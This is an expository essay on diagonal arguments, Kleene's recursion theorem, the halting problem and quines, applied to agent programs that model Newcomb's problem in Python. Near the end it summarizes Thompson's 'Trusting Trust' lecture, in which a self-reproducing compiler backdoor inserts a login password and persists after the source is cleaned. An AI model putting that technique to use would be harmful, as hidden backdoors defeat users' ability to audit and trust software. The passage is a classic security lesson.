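# Diagonalization, recursion theorems and agent programs that refer to themselves

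## Programs, their codes and what they compute

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems programs can solve. Some of its best-known theorems concern self-reference. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, guarantees that a program can compute with its own source code. Gödel's diagonal lemma is a similar result for arithmetic. For any property that a formula can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own code number has that property. Both results are related to the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

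Since about 2010, people working on decision theory, many of them on the forum LessWrong, have applied these theorems to agents. They model an agent as a program that outputs an action, and its surroundings as a larger program that runs the agent and computes a payoff. The agent's code is then part of the world it reasons about, and its action can depend on what it concludes about that action. How much trouble this causes depends on a few easily blurred distinctions about programs.

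### Code, behaviour and output

A program's code is its text. Computers store text as a sequence of bytes, which can also be read as a number in base 256. In ASCII, the expression `x+x` is the number 7,875,448 and `2*x` is 3,287,672. Logicians mostly work with the numbers and programmers with the texts, but the choice makes no difference because a short program can translate either into the other. Either way, a program can take another program's code as its input.

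A program's behaviour is the rule that connects its inputs with its outputs. Here are three one-line programs in Python, with the convention (kept throughout) that each text defines a function with the name `main`:

```python
def main(x): return x + x

def main(x): return 2 * x

def main(x): return x + 5
```

One program adds 5 to its input, and two others double it. On input 5 all three output 10, so a single run tells us little about a program's behaviour. On input 6 the first program outputs 11, while the other two output 12. The two doubling programs have different codes but the same behaviour, because they give the same output for every number.

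Every behaviour has infinitely many codes. *Recursion Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) points out that one can always add useless states to a Turing machine (the simple tape-driven computer that Alan Turing described in 1936) without changing what it does. Adding a comment to a Python program likewise changes its code but not its behaviour. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (Kavvos, 2016) likens the distinction between a behaviour and its codes to Gottlob Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star, two names for the planet Venus. Most of mathematics deals only with the object named, but a program that reads another program's text also has access to the name, and can measure its length or search it for a word.

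### Programs that never halt

Some programs run forever. The shortest example is a loop with no exit, such as `while True: pass`, and nobody would write that by accident. But it is often hard to tell from the text whether a loop ends:

```python
def main(x):
    while x != 1:
        if x % 2 == 0: x = x // 2
        else:          x = 3 * x + 1
    return x
```

A simple program takes a whole number and repeatedly applies one rule, halving the number if it is even and replacing x with 3x + 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It takes ten steps from 1,024 and 36 from 1,025. It never stops from 0, because half of 0 is 0. The Collatz conjecture is that the program stops on every positive whole number. ACM Ubiquity reports that people have tested every number up to 2^68 and that each run ended at 1, but these tests don't establish whether the program stops on every larger number. The conjecture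 was still open in late 2026, according to ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematical problems.

A program may have no output on some inputs, and its output on those inputs is called *undefined*. This means the program returns no value at all, not even a special one like 0 or an error message that another program could check for. Someone who has watched a run for a million steps cannot tell from that alone whether it will end at the next step or never.

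Some useful languages allow only programs that are certain to halt. Under mild conditions, by the diagonal argument, no such language can express its own interpreter. The proof of Kleene's second recursion theorem does not use an interpreter, but many applications of the theorem do, and a language that can express its own interpreter must allow undefined outputs. A program's behaviour is therefore a *partial function*, which may have no value at some inputs.

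The standard notation for the behaviour of the program with code e is φ_e, and φ_e(x) is its output on input x, if there is one. (Kleene preferred to write {e}(x), as Moschovakis (2010) notes in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*.) If two different codes a and b have the same behaviour, then φ_a = φ_b even though a ≠ b. An equals sign between two outputs means that both sides are defined and have the same value, or that both are undefined. The usual convention treats numbers that do not decode to a legal program as codes of a program that never halts.

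### The universal program and the substitution function

What follows relies mainly on two tools, one that runs a program from its code and one that edits the code without running it.

The *universal program* is an interpreter. It takes a code e and an input x, and outputs whatever the program with code e outputs on x:

φ_U(e, x) = φ_e(x)

where U is the interpreter's own code. In Python it takes four lines, because the built-in command `exec` does the interpreting:

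```python
def universal(code, *inputs):
    env = {}
    exec(code, env)
    return env["main"](*inputs)
```

Calling `universal("def main(x): return x + x", 5)` returns 10. Writing an interpreter from scratch takes longer, but Turing wrote one for his machines before any electronic computer existed. If the program with code e never halts on x, the universal program never halts on e and x either, because it runs the same computation.

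The *substitution function* S takes the code of a program with two inputs, together with a value for its first input, and returns the code of a new program with that value built in. The new program expects only the remaining input:

φ_{S(e, x)}(y) = φ_e(x, y)

The *s-m-n theorem*, also from Kleene's note of 1938, states that a computable S with this property exists, and that S halts on every input. (The letters come from Kleene's symbol for the general version, which builds in m inputs and leaves n open.) Here is one way to write it:

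```python
def S(code, value):
    return ("def main(*rest):\n"
            "    env = {}\n"
            "    exec(" + repr(code) + ", env)\n"
            "    return env['main'](" + repr(value) + ", *rest)\n")
```

The command `repr` turns a value into the text that stands for it, with quotation marks where they belong. Given the two-input program `def main(x, y): return x + y` and the value 3, S returns this text:

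```python
def main(*rest):
    env = {}
    exec('def main(x, y): return x + y', env)
    return env['main'](3, *rest)
```

On input 4 the new program outputs 7. This version is clumsy because the output contains the whole old program in quotation marks. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, does it more neatly in a tiny language where each program begins by listing the inputs it reads. To build in the value s for the input q, his S deletes q from that list, inserts the instruction "set q to s" right after the list, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Caporaso and Corriero (2007), in *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash*, do the same with ordinary C programs and shell scripts, arguing that a simple idea deserves simple programs.

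S never runs the program whose code it receives. Hand it the code of an endless loop and it returns promptly with the code of another endless loop. It is text editing, and people who meet the s-m-n theorem for the first time often wonder why anyone bothered to give it a name. Its use becomes clearer when the two tools meet. Let e be the code of any one-input program, and build e into the interpreter, to get the code S(U, e). Then

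φ_{S(U, e)}(x) = φ_U(e, x) = φ_e(x)

where the first step is the defining property of S and the second is the defining property of U. The new program behaves exactly as the old one does, and its text is different. This is more than a curiosity. Kavvos describes how a version of S that also simplifies the text it produces can turn an interpreter into a compiler, an observation that goes back to Yoshihiko Futamura and that led to working compiler generators.

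The theorems about self-reference hold for any way of coding programs that meets three conditions: every computable partial function has a code, there is a universal program, and there is a computable S. Turing machines meet these conditions, and so does Python if we ignore memory limits. Hartley Rogers showed that the codes of any two such systems can be matched one-to-one by a computable function that preserves behaviour.

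### Newcomb's problem as a program

An *agent program* is a program whose output is read as an action. A *world program* runs or contains the agent program and returns a payoff. The standard small example comes from a puzzle that physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and philosopher Robert Nozick later made famous.

In the puzzle, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast your choice, and has put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Since the money is in place when you choose, taking both seems to gain you $1,000 whatever the closed box holds. Yet people who take only the closed box usually get the million. Nozick found that people split about evenly between the two choices, and that almost all of them thought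 the answer was obvious.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned the puzzle into a few lines of code. In ordinary Python, and with more telling names for the boxes, his world program looks like this:

```python
def world():
    closed_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

The agent program returns 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both boxes. The line that fills the closed box acts as the predictor by running the agent to forecast its action. The next line runs the agent again to get its actual choice, and counts the $1,000 only if the agent takes both boxes.

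If `agent()` returns 1, the closed box holds $1,000,000 and the open box adds nothing, so the payoff is $1,000,000. If it returns 2, the closed box is empty and the open box adds $1,000, so the payoff is $1,000.

The informal puzzle seems to allow two more outcomes, and much of the argument about it concerns them. The payoff would be $1,001,000 if the forecast were 1 and the choice 2, and nothing if the forecast were 2 and the choice 1. Neither can happen in Slepnev's program, because both calls to `agent()` run the same code, which takes no input, uses no randomness and keeps no memory between calls, so they return the same number. The informal puzzle also leaves out the possibility that `agent()` never halts, in which case `world()` never halts either and the payoff is undefined.

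One can dispute whether this code represents Newcomb's story fairly, since a predictor might make forecasts without running the agent. But the code is unambiguous, and an agent that returns 1 does better in it than an agent that returns 2.

### Why an agent might need its own code

`world()` takes no input, so the payoff is a fixed number once someone has written both programs, as Nesov (2010) points out in *Controlling Constant Programs*. In an ordinary control problem, somebody supplies the outcome as a function of a variable, and the task is to pick the best value for that variable. Here there is no variable, so the agent has to find out for itself where in the world program's text the payoff depends on what it does.

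In Slepnev's version, the calls to the agent are easy to find because the world's code contains the text `agent()`. An agent with access to that code could replace each call with the constant 1 and run the result, do the same with the constant 2, and return whichever number paid more. The two runs would yield $1,000,000 and $1,000, so it would return 1. It doesn't need to know its own code. When a commenter asked what Slepnev's own proposal (an agent that searches for proofs about the payoff) added to this method, Slepnev conceded that it was not much, but said his agent would notice if the world called some `agent2()` that provably returned the same value.

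That case is where the simple recipe breaks down. Consider a world program without the helpful label:

```python
def world():
    closed_box = 0 if forecast() == 2 else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if choice() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

Here `forecast()` and `choice()` are both copies of the agent, perhaps rewritten so that their code differs but their behaviour is the same. A search for the word "agent" finds nothing. Suppose the agent recognises `choice()` as a copy of itself but treats `forecast()` as an unrelated part of its environment. It will reason that the closed box holds some amount c, that returning 1 yields c and that returning 2 yields c + 1,000, so it will return 2. But then `forecast()` also returns 2, c is 0, and the agent earns $1,000 when it could have earned $1,000,000.

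To avoid the mistake, the agent needs to compare `forecast()` with something, most obviously its own code. If `forecast()` is an exact copy, comparing the texts is enough. If it is a rewritten copy, the agent must show that two different codes have the same behaviour, which is much harder, and no program can do it correctly in every case.

Slepnev stipulates that the agent can access the source code of both programs. It is not obvious that he can assume this, because the agent program takes no input. A Python program could open its own file on disk, but that file is effectively an input, and Hadzilacos remarks that Turing machines have no direct way to obtain their own code. The text would have to be inside the program already, and simply quoting it there fails. The program `print("hello")` outputs `hello`, which is not its code. Putting that whole program between the quotation marks of a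 new `print` gives a program that outputs the old program's code, not its own. Repeating the step gives a longer program that still outputs only the code of the one before it. In general, a text that contained a complete quotation of itself, plus even one more character to do something with the quotation, would have to be longer than itself.

An agent has this difficulty with the world program's code as well as its own, because the world program includes the agent, and storing the full text of one means storing the other. The length argument correctly rules out a program that holds its whole code as a quotation. However, it assumes that a program must store a text in full to use it, and a program might instead compute the text from something shorter.

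## The diagonal argument, as refutation and as construction

A program can compute its own text from something shorter. The technique comes from Cantor's diagonal argument, which is older than computers and shows that some lists are always incomplete. Under slightly different assumptions, the same short argument shows that certain objects must exist.

### Cantor's argument

Here is a table of 0s and 1s, with rows and columns numbered from 0:

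```
         0  1  2  3
row 0    0  1  1  0
row 1    1  1  0  0
row 2    0  0  0  1
row 3    1  0  1  1
```

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is 0 1 0 1. Swapping the 0s and 1s turns it into 1 0 1 0. This row differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1, and so on, so it is not one of the four rows.

With four rows this is unsurprising, since there are 16 possible rows of this length and at least 12 must be missing. But the same argument works for any endless list of endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The swapped diagonal differs from sequence n at place n, for every n, so it is not on the list. Therefore no list contains every such sequence. Adding the missing sequence at the top doesn't help, because the new list has its own swapped diagonal, which is also missing. Cantor wrote m and w where we write 0 and 1. Roberts, in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal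 argument*, identifies the exchange of the two symbols as a key ingredient of the proof.

### When the new row is already in the table

We can replace the swap with any rule f that turns table entries into table entries. Applying f to each entry on the diagonal produces a row. If the table doesn't contain that row, the table is incomplete, as in Cantor's case.

Suppose instead that the new row is there, as row r, and let y be its entry in column r. This entry lies on the diagonal. Row r came from applying f to the diagonal, so its entry in column r is also f(y). Therefore y = f(y), which means y is a *fixed point* of f, a value that f leaves unchanged.

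For an example, add a third symbol, a dash, and let f swap 0 and 1 but leave the dash alone:

```
         0  1  2
row 0    0  1  1
row 1    1  1  0
row 2    1  0  –
```

The diagonal is 0 1 –, and f turns it into 1 0 –, which is row 2. That row meets the diagonal at the dash, the only symbol that f doesn't change. If the table could contain only 0 and 1, no value in the bottom right corner would make row 2 the swapped diagonal.

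Owings (1973), in *Diagonalization and the Recursion Theorem*, used this observation to explain Kleene's theorem, whose usual proofs he found unmotivated and "barbarically short". He describes the theorem as the result of a diagonal argument that fails. He also gives an example of a diagonal argument that succeeds. Let the rows be all the sequences of 0s and 1s that eventually repeat, which are the binary expansions of fractions. Swapping the 0s and 1s in such a sequence gives another sequence that eventually repeats. So if the diagonal were a row, its swapped version would also be a row, and the swap would have a fixed point. The swap has no fixed point, so the diagonal never starts repeating and is the binary expansion of an irrational number.

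Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of his 1969 paper, put both directions into one theorem. He worked in category theory, a general theory of structures and the maps between them, but for plain sets the theorem is short. Let S be a set whose members label both the rows and the columns, and let Y be the set of possible entries. Let g assign to each s in S a function g(s) from S to Y, so that g(s)(t) is the entry in row s and column t. The theorem is that if every function from S to Y equals g(s) for some s, then every function f from Y to Y has a fixed point. The proof:

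1. Given f, define h(s) = f(g(s)(s)) for every s in S.
2. Since h is a function from S to Y, h = g(r) for some r in S.
3. Then g(r)(r) = h(r) = f(g(r)(r)), so g(r)(r) is a fixed point of f.

Cantor's argument is the contrapositive. If some f has no fixed point, no g can produce every function from S to Y. When Y is {0, 1}, the function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no g can produce every function from S to {0, 1}. Each of these functions picks out a subset of S, so every set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members.

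The version for plain sets is almost useless as a source of fixed points, because the assumption about g can hold only when Y has a single member. If Y has at least two members, some f has no fixed point, such as the function that sends one member to a second and everything else to the first. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003), which retells Lawvere's theorem without category theory, explains that this version can still be useful if we allow only functions of a certain kind, such as the computable ones, since every function of that kind may have a fixed point. The proof also uses only one row, h, so f has a fixed point whenever the table contains the row made from f, even if it lacks most conceivable rows.

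Roberts later looked for the weakest assumptions under which the proof works. It needs little more than a way to copy s, so that s can serve as both row and column.

### The table of all programs

In the table that matters here, each row belongs to a program, and the columns are the same programs' codes, used as inputs. The entry in row e and column x is φ_e(x), with a dash if that output is undefined. (A crash counts as undefined too.)

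Four programs are enough to show how it works. Program a is `def main(x): return 0`. Program b is `def main(x): return int("while" in x)`, which outputs 1 if its input contains the word "while" and 0 if not. Program c ignores its input and runs the endless loop `while True: pass`. Program d swaps the diagonal. Its text starts with the interpreter `universal` given earlier and ends with these two lines:

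```python
def main(x):
    return 1 if universal(x, x) == 0 else 0
```

Given a code x, it runs program x on x itself. If the output is 0 it returns 1, and if the output is anything else it returns 0. This is the part of the table where the four programs meet:

```
       a  b  c  d
a      0  0  0  0
b      0  1  1  0
c      –  –  –  –
d      1  0  –  –
```

Program b outputs 1 on its own code because that code contains the word "while". Row d is the diagonal with 0 and 1 swapped, and it is in the table because d is also a program.

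The corner entry is the output of d on its own code. If it were 0 it would have to be 1, and if it were any other value it would have to be 0. When we run d on its own code, it starts the interpreter on d with input d, which starts the interpreter on d with input d, and so on, so no level ever receives an output to swap. (Real Python stops with an error after about a thousand nested calls.) The entry is therefore undefined, which is consistent because d has no output if the call it is waiting for never returns. The swap has no fixed point among 0 and 1, but it gains one when we add "undefined" as a value.

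This is why a list of all programs can be complete when a list of all sequences of 0s and 1s cannot. The diagonal argument also gives the proof, only outlined earlier, that a language whose programs always halt can't express its own interpreter. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, gives the argument for lists of functions. Suppose that k₀, k₁, k₂, ... are all the computable functions that are defined on every input, and that some program computes kᵢ(x) from i and x. Then kₓ(x) + 1 is also computable and defined for every x. So it is on the list as some kᵣ, and setting x = r gives kᵣ(r) = kᵣ(r) + 1. No number satisfies this, and kᵣ(r) can't be undefined, because every function on the list is defined on every input.

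Kleene ran into the same obstacle as a student. His teacher Alonzo Church had proposed that the functions calculable by a mechanical method are exactly those definable in the λ-calculus, a formal system. Kleene (1981) recalled trying to disprove this by diagonalizing out of the class, and realizing that the diagonalization "cannot be done effectively". Disproving the proposal this way would have required a mechanical method for picking out the definitions that give a value for every input. Kleene became a supporter of Church's thesis overnight.

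The liar paradox has the same structure. Moschovakis, in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, reads the sentence "this sentence is not true" as an instruction for finding its own truth value: carry out this instruction, then return the opposite of the result. The procedure never finishes, so the sentence has no truth value. The "truthteller", "this sentence is true", becomes an instruction to carry out that same instruction and return the result unchanged. This procedure never finishes either, even though both "true" and "false" would be consistent answers.

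### The halting problem

Some people reply to the liar paradox that the sentence is meaningless, neither true nor false. Yanofsky discusses a sentence designed to block this reply, in effect "this sentence is false or meaningless". If the sentence is meaningless, its claim holds, so it is true. The rule now turns "true" into "false" and both "false" and "meaningless" into "true", so none of the three values is a fixed point.

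A program could do the same to the table of programs if it could return a value wherever another program's output is undefined. For that it would need to find out that the output is undefined, and watching the run is no use. Suppose, then, that someone has written a halting test: a program `halts(e, x)` that always stops, and correctly returns True if program e halts on input x and False if it doesn't. With this test and the interpreter pasted in above, we can write

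```python
def main(x):
    if not halts(x, x): return 1
    return 1 if universal(x, x) == 0 else 0
```

This program applies a new rule f to the diagonal. The rule turns "undefined" into 1, 0 into 1, and every other value into 0, so it has no fixed point. But the program has a code, r, so its outputs form row r of the table, and the entry where that row meets the diagonal must be a fixed point of f. This contradiction shows that no such halting test exists.

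The argument also shows how to use any proposed halting test that always returns True or False to build a program r that the test gets wrong. If the test returns False for r on input r, then r returns 1, so it halts. If the test returns True, r runs r on r, which calls the test again, gets True again and starts another run, without end. The argument doesn't rule out tests that sometimes return nothing. A program that runs e on x and returns True if the run ends is never wrong, but it returns nothing when the run goes on forever.

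Avigad derives the same result from the fact that there is no computable table of all the computable functions that are defined everywhere. With a halting test, one could build such a table by replacing every undefined entry in the table of programs with 0. But adding 1 to each entry on the new table's diagonal would give a computable function that is defined everywhere and differs from every row.

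### Where the self-reference comes from

Self-reference doesn't appear in Lawvere's three-line proof. Owings thought that something like it must be present wherever his theorem applies, but was "not sure how to make it precise". Yanofsky points out that Cantor's argument doesn't need the diagonal. It works as long as each row is assigned its own column and the new row differs from that row there. He asks whether self-reference really plays a role, and leaves the question open.

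In *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene* (2006), the logician Haim Gaifman traces self-reference to functions whose names belong to the domain on which the functions act. A *naming system* consists of a non-empty set D in which some members are names. If a is a name, {a} is the function it names, which maps one or more members of D to a member of D. Another function, type, specifies which members are names and how many inputs each named function takes. For programs, D can be the set of all texts, with {a} as the behaviour of the program a. Since a is itself in D, we can form the diagonal, {a}(a). Similarly, in arithmetic, a formula with a gap for a number can be applied to its own code number.

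Gaifman proves a fixed-point theorem for such systems under quite general conditions. Its special cases include the fixed-point theorem behind Gödel's proof and Kleene's recursion theorem. The theorem also covers several equations at once, where each unknown may depend on the others, and it handles partial functions by adding "undefined" values. Smullyan had already derived Gödel's argument and a generalised recursion theorem from one abstract construction in *Fixed points and self-reference* (1984). Gaifman also claims that Gödel probably reached his proof from Cantor's through Richard's paradox, so a proof that looks like a magic trick came from a natural line of thought.

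Richard's paradox concerns English phrases that define numbers between 0 and 1. If we list them in alphabetical order, we can define a number whose nth digit is nine minus the nth digit of the number that phrase n defines. No digit equals nine minus itself, so this number differs from every number on the list, yet we have just defined it in English. Yanofsky reports a suggestion by Jay Kangel that "phrase that defines a number" is not a well-defined notion, since the number a phrase defines can depend on an unsettled conjecture. The table of programs suggests a more specific diagnosis. If our phrase is number m on the list, we can't find the mth digit of its number without already having found that digit, so the phrase fails to define a number for the same reason that program d has no output on its own code.

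Yanofsky's survey fits more than a dozen results into the one scheme. The refutations include Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and the halting problem. For the constructions, he fills the table with behaviours to get Kleene's recursion theorem, and with sentences, counting provably equivalent ones as equal, to get the diagonal lemma. His example of a time traveller who shoots his own grandfather, however, only redescribes the puzzle in the scheme's notation and proves nothing about time travel. Yanofsky also concedes that his treatment doesn't resolve Richard's paradox.

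### Which fixed point, and is it any use?

Other fixed-point theorems offer different guarantees. Banach's theorem covers rules that bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. For example, the rule f(y) = y/2 + 1, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and it approaches 2, its only fixed point, from any starting number. Brouwer's theorem covers continuous maps of a disc into itself, and guarantees a fixed point without showing where it is. *Fixed Point Discussion*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, contrasts both kinds with the diagonal kind, which comes with a recipe for the fixed point. The recipe uses a program that runs its input on itself and applies f to the result, and the fixed point is what this program produces when given its own code.

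If f has several fixed points, the recipe doesn't settle which one we get, because programs with the same behaviour but different code can give different ones. In an example from Owings, f leaves everything unchanged, so every value is a fixed point. Consider the program that runs its input on itself and returns the output. The obvious version never halts on its own code. Another version first checks whether the input is its own code, returns 7 if it is, and otherwise does what the obvious version does. Kleene's second recursion theorem lets us write a program that makes this check. The two programs have the same behaviour: for every x, each outputs whatever program x outputs on x. Yet the first has no output on its own code, while the second outputs 7 on its own. Any other number would work in place of 7.

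The fixed point need not be useful. Kleene remarked that his recursion theorem separates the question of whether a function is definable from the question of where it has a value, which may be nowhere. If we ask for a program that outputs 1 on 0, and on any larger x outputs x times its own output on x − 1, the theorem provides one, and it computes factorials. If we ask for a program whose output on x is always one more than its own output on x, the theorem provides that too, but the program never halts on any input.

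## Quines: how a program gets hold of its own text

A program can't output its own code by quoting all of it inside a `print`. Each new layer of quotation adds at least nine characters to the program, so the program is always longer than its output.

The way out is to quote only part of the text and use the quotation twice. It works in English too:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

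Anyone who obeys this instruction writes the quoted words once without quotation marks and once with them, which reproduces the whole instruction. The unquoted words are the command, and the quoted words are the data it needs. The instruction contains no phrase like "this instruction" that refers to itself. Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, excludes commands like "print this sentence" because the question is whether much weaker means can have the same effect.

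A *quine* is a program that takes no input and outputs its own code. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter named such programs after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

### A two-line quine, step by step

The University of Waterloo's course notes on the recursion theorem give this example in Python:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a 20-character template in the variable `s`. The template consists of `s = %r` (six characters), a line break (one), and `print(s %% s)` (13). The code writes the line break as the two characters `\n`, but `s` stores it as one character.

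The second line fills in the template. In Python, `s % s` fills the gaps in the text on the left with the value on the right, and here both are the same text. Python copies the template from left to right, but replaces `%r` with the value as `repr` would write it, in quotation marks and with the line break written as `\n` again. It replaces `%%` with a single percent sign.

```
template       output                       characters
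s =            s =                           4
%r             's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'      23
(line break)   (line break)                  1
print(s        print(s                       8
%%             %                             1
 s)             s)                           3
```

(The counts 4 and 8 include a space at the end.) The program and its output consist of the same 40 characters in the same order, with 27 in the first line, 12 in the second and a line break between them. `print` adds a line break at the end, so the saved file should end with one too.

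The percent sign must be doubled because Python would treat a single one as another gap and raise an error for lack of a value to put there. Other small slips can also break a quine. If we leave a stray space at the end of the first line, the program is no longer a quine, because it outputs the version without the space, which is a quine.

### Putting the text to work

Printing the text is the least interesting thing to do with it. The next program stores its own code in a variable and then counts the characters:

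```python
s = 's = %r\ntext = s %% s\nprint(len(text))'
text = s % s
print(len(text))
```

It prints 75, which is its own length. If we change `len(text)` to `text[::-1]` in both places, the program prints its code backwards, starting with `)]1-::[txet(tnirp`. The last line can be any program at all, of any length, as long as the template contains it too. Keeping the two in step by hand is tedious, so it is better to let another program do it:

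```python
def build(task):
    s = "s = %r\ntext = s %% s\n" + task.replace("%", "%%")
    return s % s
```

The function `build` takes the text of a task that uses the variable `text` and returns a complete program in which `text` holds that program's own code. Given `print(len(text))`, it returns the program above.

The Waterloo notes do the same for Turing machines, with three machines that run one after another. The first writes the code of the other two on the tape. The second works out the code of the first, which is easy because the first only writes a fixed text, and then assembles the code of all three. The third carries out the task. The second machine is the same for every task. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, such a program exists for every computable task.

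No machine starts out with its own code, as Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, points out. It spends the first part of its run constructing it. One of Fenner's exercises asks for a program that recognises its own code in its input. With `build`, the task takes one line:

```python
def main(x): return "That's me!" if x == text else "Nope, not me"
```

Replacing the body with `return x.count(text)` gives a program that searches another text for copies of its code and counts them.

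### An agent that reconstructs its world

This is enough to build an agent for the version of Newcomb's problem in which no helpful label marks the agent's copies. The agent can't store the world program's full code, which contains its own, but it can store the rest, with gaps where its own code belongs, and fill the gaps once it has computed its own text. Here is the task to give to `build`:

```python
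rest = """def universal(code):
    env = {}
    exec(code, env)
    return env["main"]()

def main():
    closed_box = 0 if universal(AGENT) == 2 else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if universal(AGENT) == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
"""

def decide(text, world):
    call = "universal(" + repr(text) + ")"
    payoff = {}
    for action in (1, 2):
        env = {}
        exec(world.replace(call, str(action)), env)
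        payoff[action] = env["main"]()
    return max(payoff, key=payoff.get)

def main():
    world = rest.replace("AGENT", repr(text))
    return decide(text, world)
```

The last function reconstructs the world program, which contains the agent's code twice and is therefore more than twice as long as the agent. The function `decide` then searches the world's code for places where the world runs an exact copy of the agent. As in the labelled version, it tries the constants 1 and 2 in those places. It returns 1, which earns $1,000,000 when the real world program runs.

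`decide` does not depend on where the world's code came from, so it would also work for an agent that received that code as an input. A different `decide` could use the two texts in another way, such as by searching for proofs about them. This one recognises only exact copies, so it would miss a rewritten one. If `decide` ran the world's code without editing it first, the world would run the agent, which would run the world again, and neither would ever halt.

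### Why the program does not grow without limit

A finite program can have complete access to its own code. This may seem impossible because the code would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain a description of that description, and so on.

In the programs above, the descent stops after one level, because the template describes everything except its own quotation, which it replaces with the two characters `%r`. If the task has L characters, and none of them needs escaping inside quotation marks or a template, the program that `build` returns has exactly 2L + 43 characters. The 16-character task `print(len(text))` gives a program of 75 characters, and a task of a million characters gives one of 2,000,043. So access to its own text roughly doubles a program's length. The program also needs memory to hold the reconstructed text while it runs, but that text is no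 longer than the program.

The mathematician John von Neumann discussed the same worry about machines that build machines in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948. Living things reproduce with no loss of complexity. But a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so one would expect every machine to be more complicated than its products.

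Von Neumann imagined a machine made of three smaller machines, floating in a reservoir of spare parts of about a dozen kinds. Machine A builds whatever machine an instruction describes, machine B copies any instruction, and machine C controls the other two. C has A build the described machine and B copy the instruction, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the three together are called D, then D carrying an instruction that describes D can reproduce itself, because A builds a second D and C inserts B's copy of the instruction into it.

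The instruction describes D without the instruction inserted, just as the template leaves out its own quotation. Von Neumann stressed that this involves no vicious circle. D is complete before the instruction is written, and inserting the instruction doesn't change D. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* attributes the escape from paradox to using the description in two ways. B copies it without interpreting it, and A interprets it in order to build.

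If the instruction describes both D and another machine F, the result reproduces itself and also builds F. A random change to the part that describes F leaves the offspring able to reproduce, but they build something other than F. Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and this kind of change to a non-lethal mutation.

### Reading the file instead

A Python program can print its own code much more simply:

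```python
print(open(__file__).read())
```

Programmers regard this as cheating, because the file is an input and a quine takes none. Also, if someone edits the file after the program has started, the program may print code that isn't running. If we pass the program's text to `universal`, the program crashes, because its text came from a string and `__file__` has no value. The copies of the agent in the world program above would have the same problem if they read their source from a file, since `universal` runs them from quotations. The quine construction works there because everything it needs is in the text.

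One advantage of reading the file is that the result stays correct when the program is edited. If we add a comment to the last line of the program that prints 75, the program gets longer but still prints 75, because the template doesn't include the comment. A program that measured its own file would print the new length. The variable `text` is correct only because the programmer made the template match the rest of the program, and nothing in the program checks that it does.

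This gives some support to the complaint that such a program has only a copy of itself. It never inspects the code that is running, but computes a text that should match it. If the construction is correct, though, any question about the code has the same answer for the copy. Code is text, and two copies of a text have the same length, contain the same words and, under the same interpreter, produce the same outputs.

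A program can't use its own text to distinguish one run from another. For example, the Newcomb program runs the agent's code once to make the forecast and once to make the choice. The variable `text` has the same value in both runs, so the agent can't use it to find out which run it is in. Reading a file wouldn't help either if both runs read the same file.

Fenner claims that the construction refutes the old argument that machines can't act like humans because humans are self-aware and machines aren't. This seems too strong. The program that prints its code backwards has complete access to its text, but few people who make that argument would call it self-aware.

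### What the text leaves to the interpreter

A quine contains its whole text, but not the rules for running it. The two-line example relies on Python's rules for `%r`, `%%` and `print`. In a variant of Python where `%r` used double quotation marks, the example's output would differ from its code in two characters.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, starts with a self-reproducing program in C. Strictly speaking, as Thompson admits, the program he shows prints a self-reproducing program and is not one itself. He needed two of its properties: another program can easily write it, and it can carry any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest.

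The lecture then turns to the C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions that the machine can execute. The compiler is itself written in C, so an older compiled version has to translate each new one. Suppose we want the compiler to accept `\v` as the name of the vertical tab, a character whose number is 11. We first write 11 into the compiler's source code and compile it. We can then replace 11 with `\v` in the source, because the compiled version supplies the number. The compiler still translates `\v` correctly, even though the number no longer appears in its source code.

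Thompson used the same gap to hide a back door. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password he had chosen. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change. Whenever the compiler translated its own source, it used a self-reproducing program like the one at the start of the lecture to insert both changes into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, and every later compiler would still contain them.

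Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect anyone from untrusted code. He used a compiler as his example, but said that an assembler or processor microcode would have worked as well. The same applies to an agent that computes its own text. Even if the text is exactly right, the agent's conclusions about its own behaviour may be false if the interpreter doesn't follow the rules the agent assumes.

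### Are all quines alike?

Quines in different languages look very different, but people who have written a few tend to feel that they are all the same program. Moss turned this feeling into a theorem about a very small language. The language has an empty program, ε, and a program d. We can combine programs p and q as p + q, which means "do p, then q", or as p @ q, which is the output of p when its input is q.

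The program d does the work of the template. Given a program x, it outputs a new program that adds x to the end of its input and then runs x on the result. As an equation:

(d @ x) @ y = x @ (y + x)

A quine is a program t that outputs itself on empty input, so t @ ε = t. The empty program is trivially a quine. Another is d @ d, because (d @ d) @ ε = d @ (ε + d) = d @ d.

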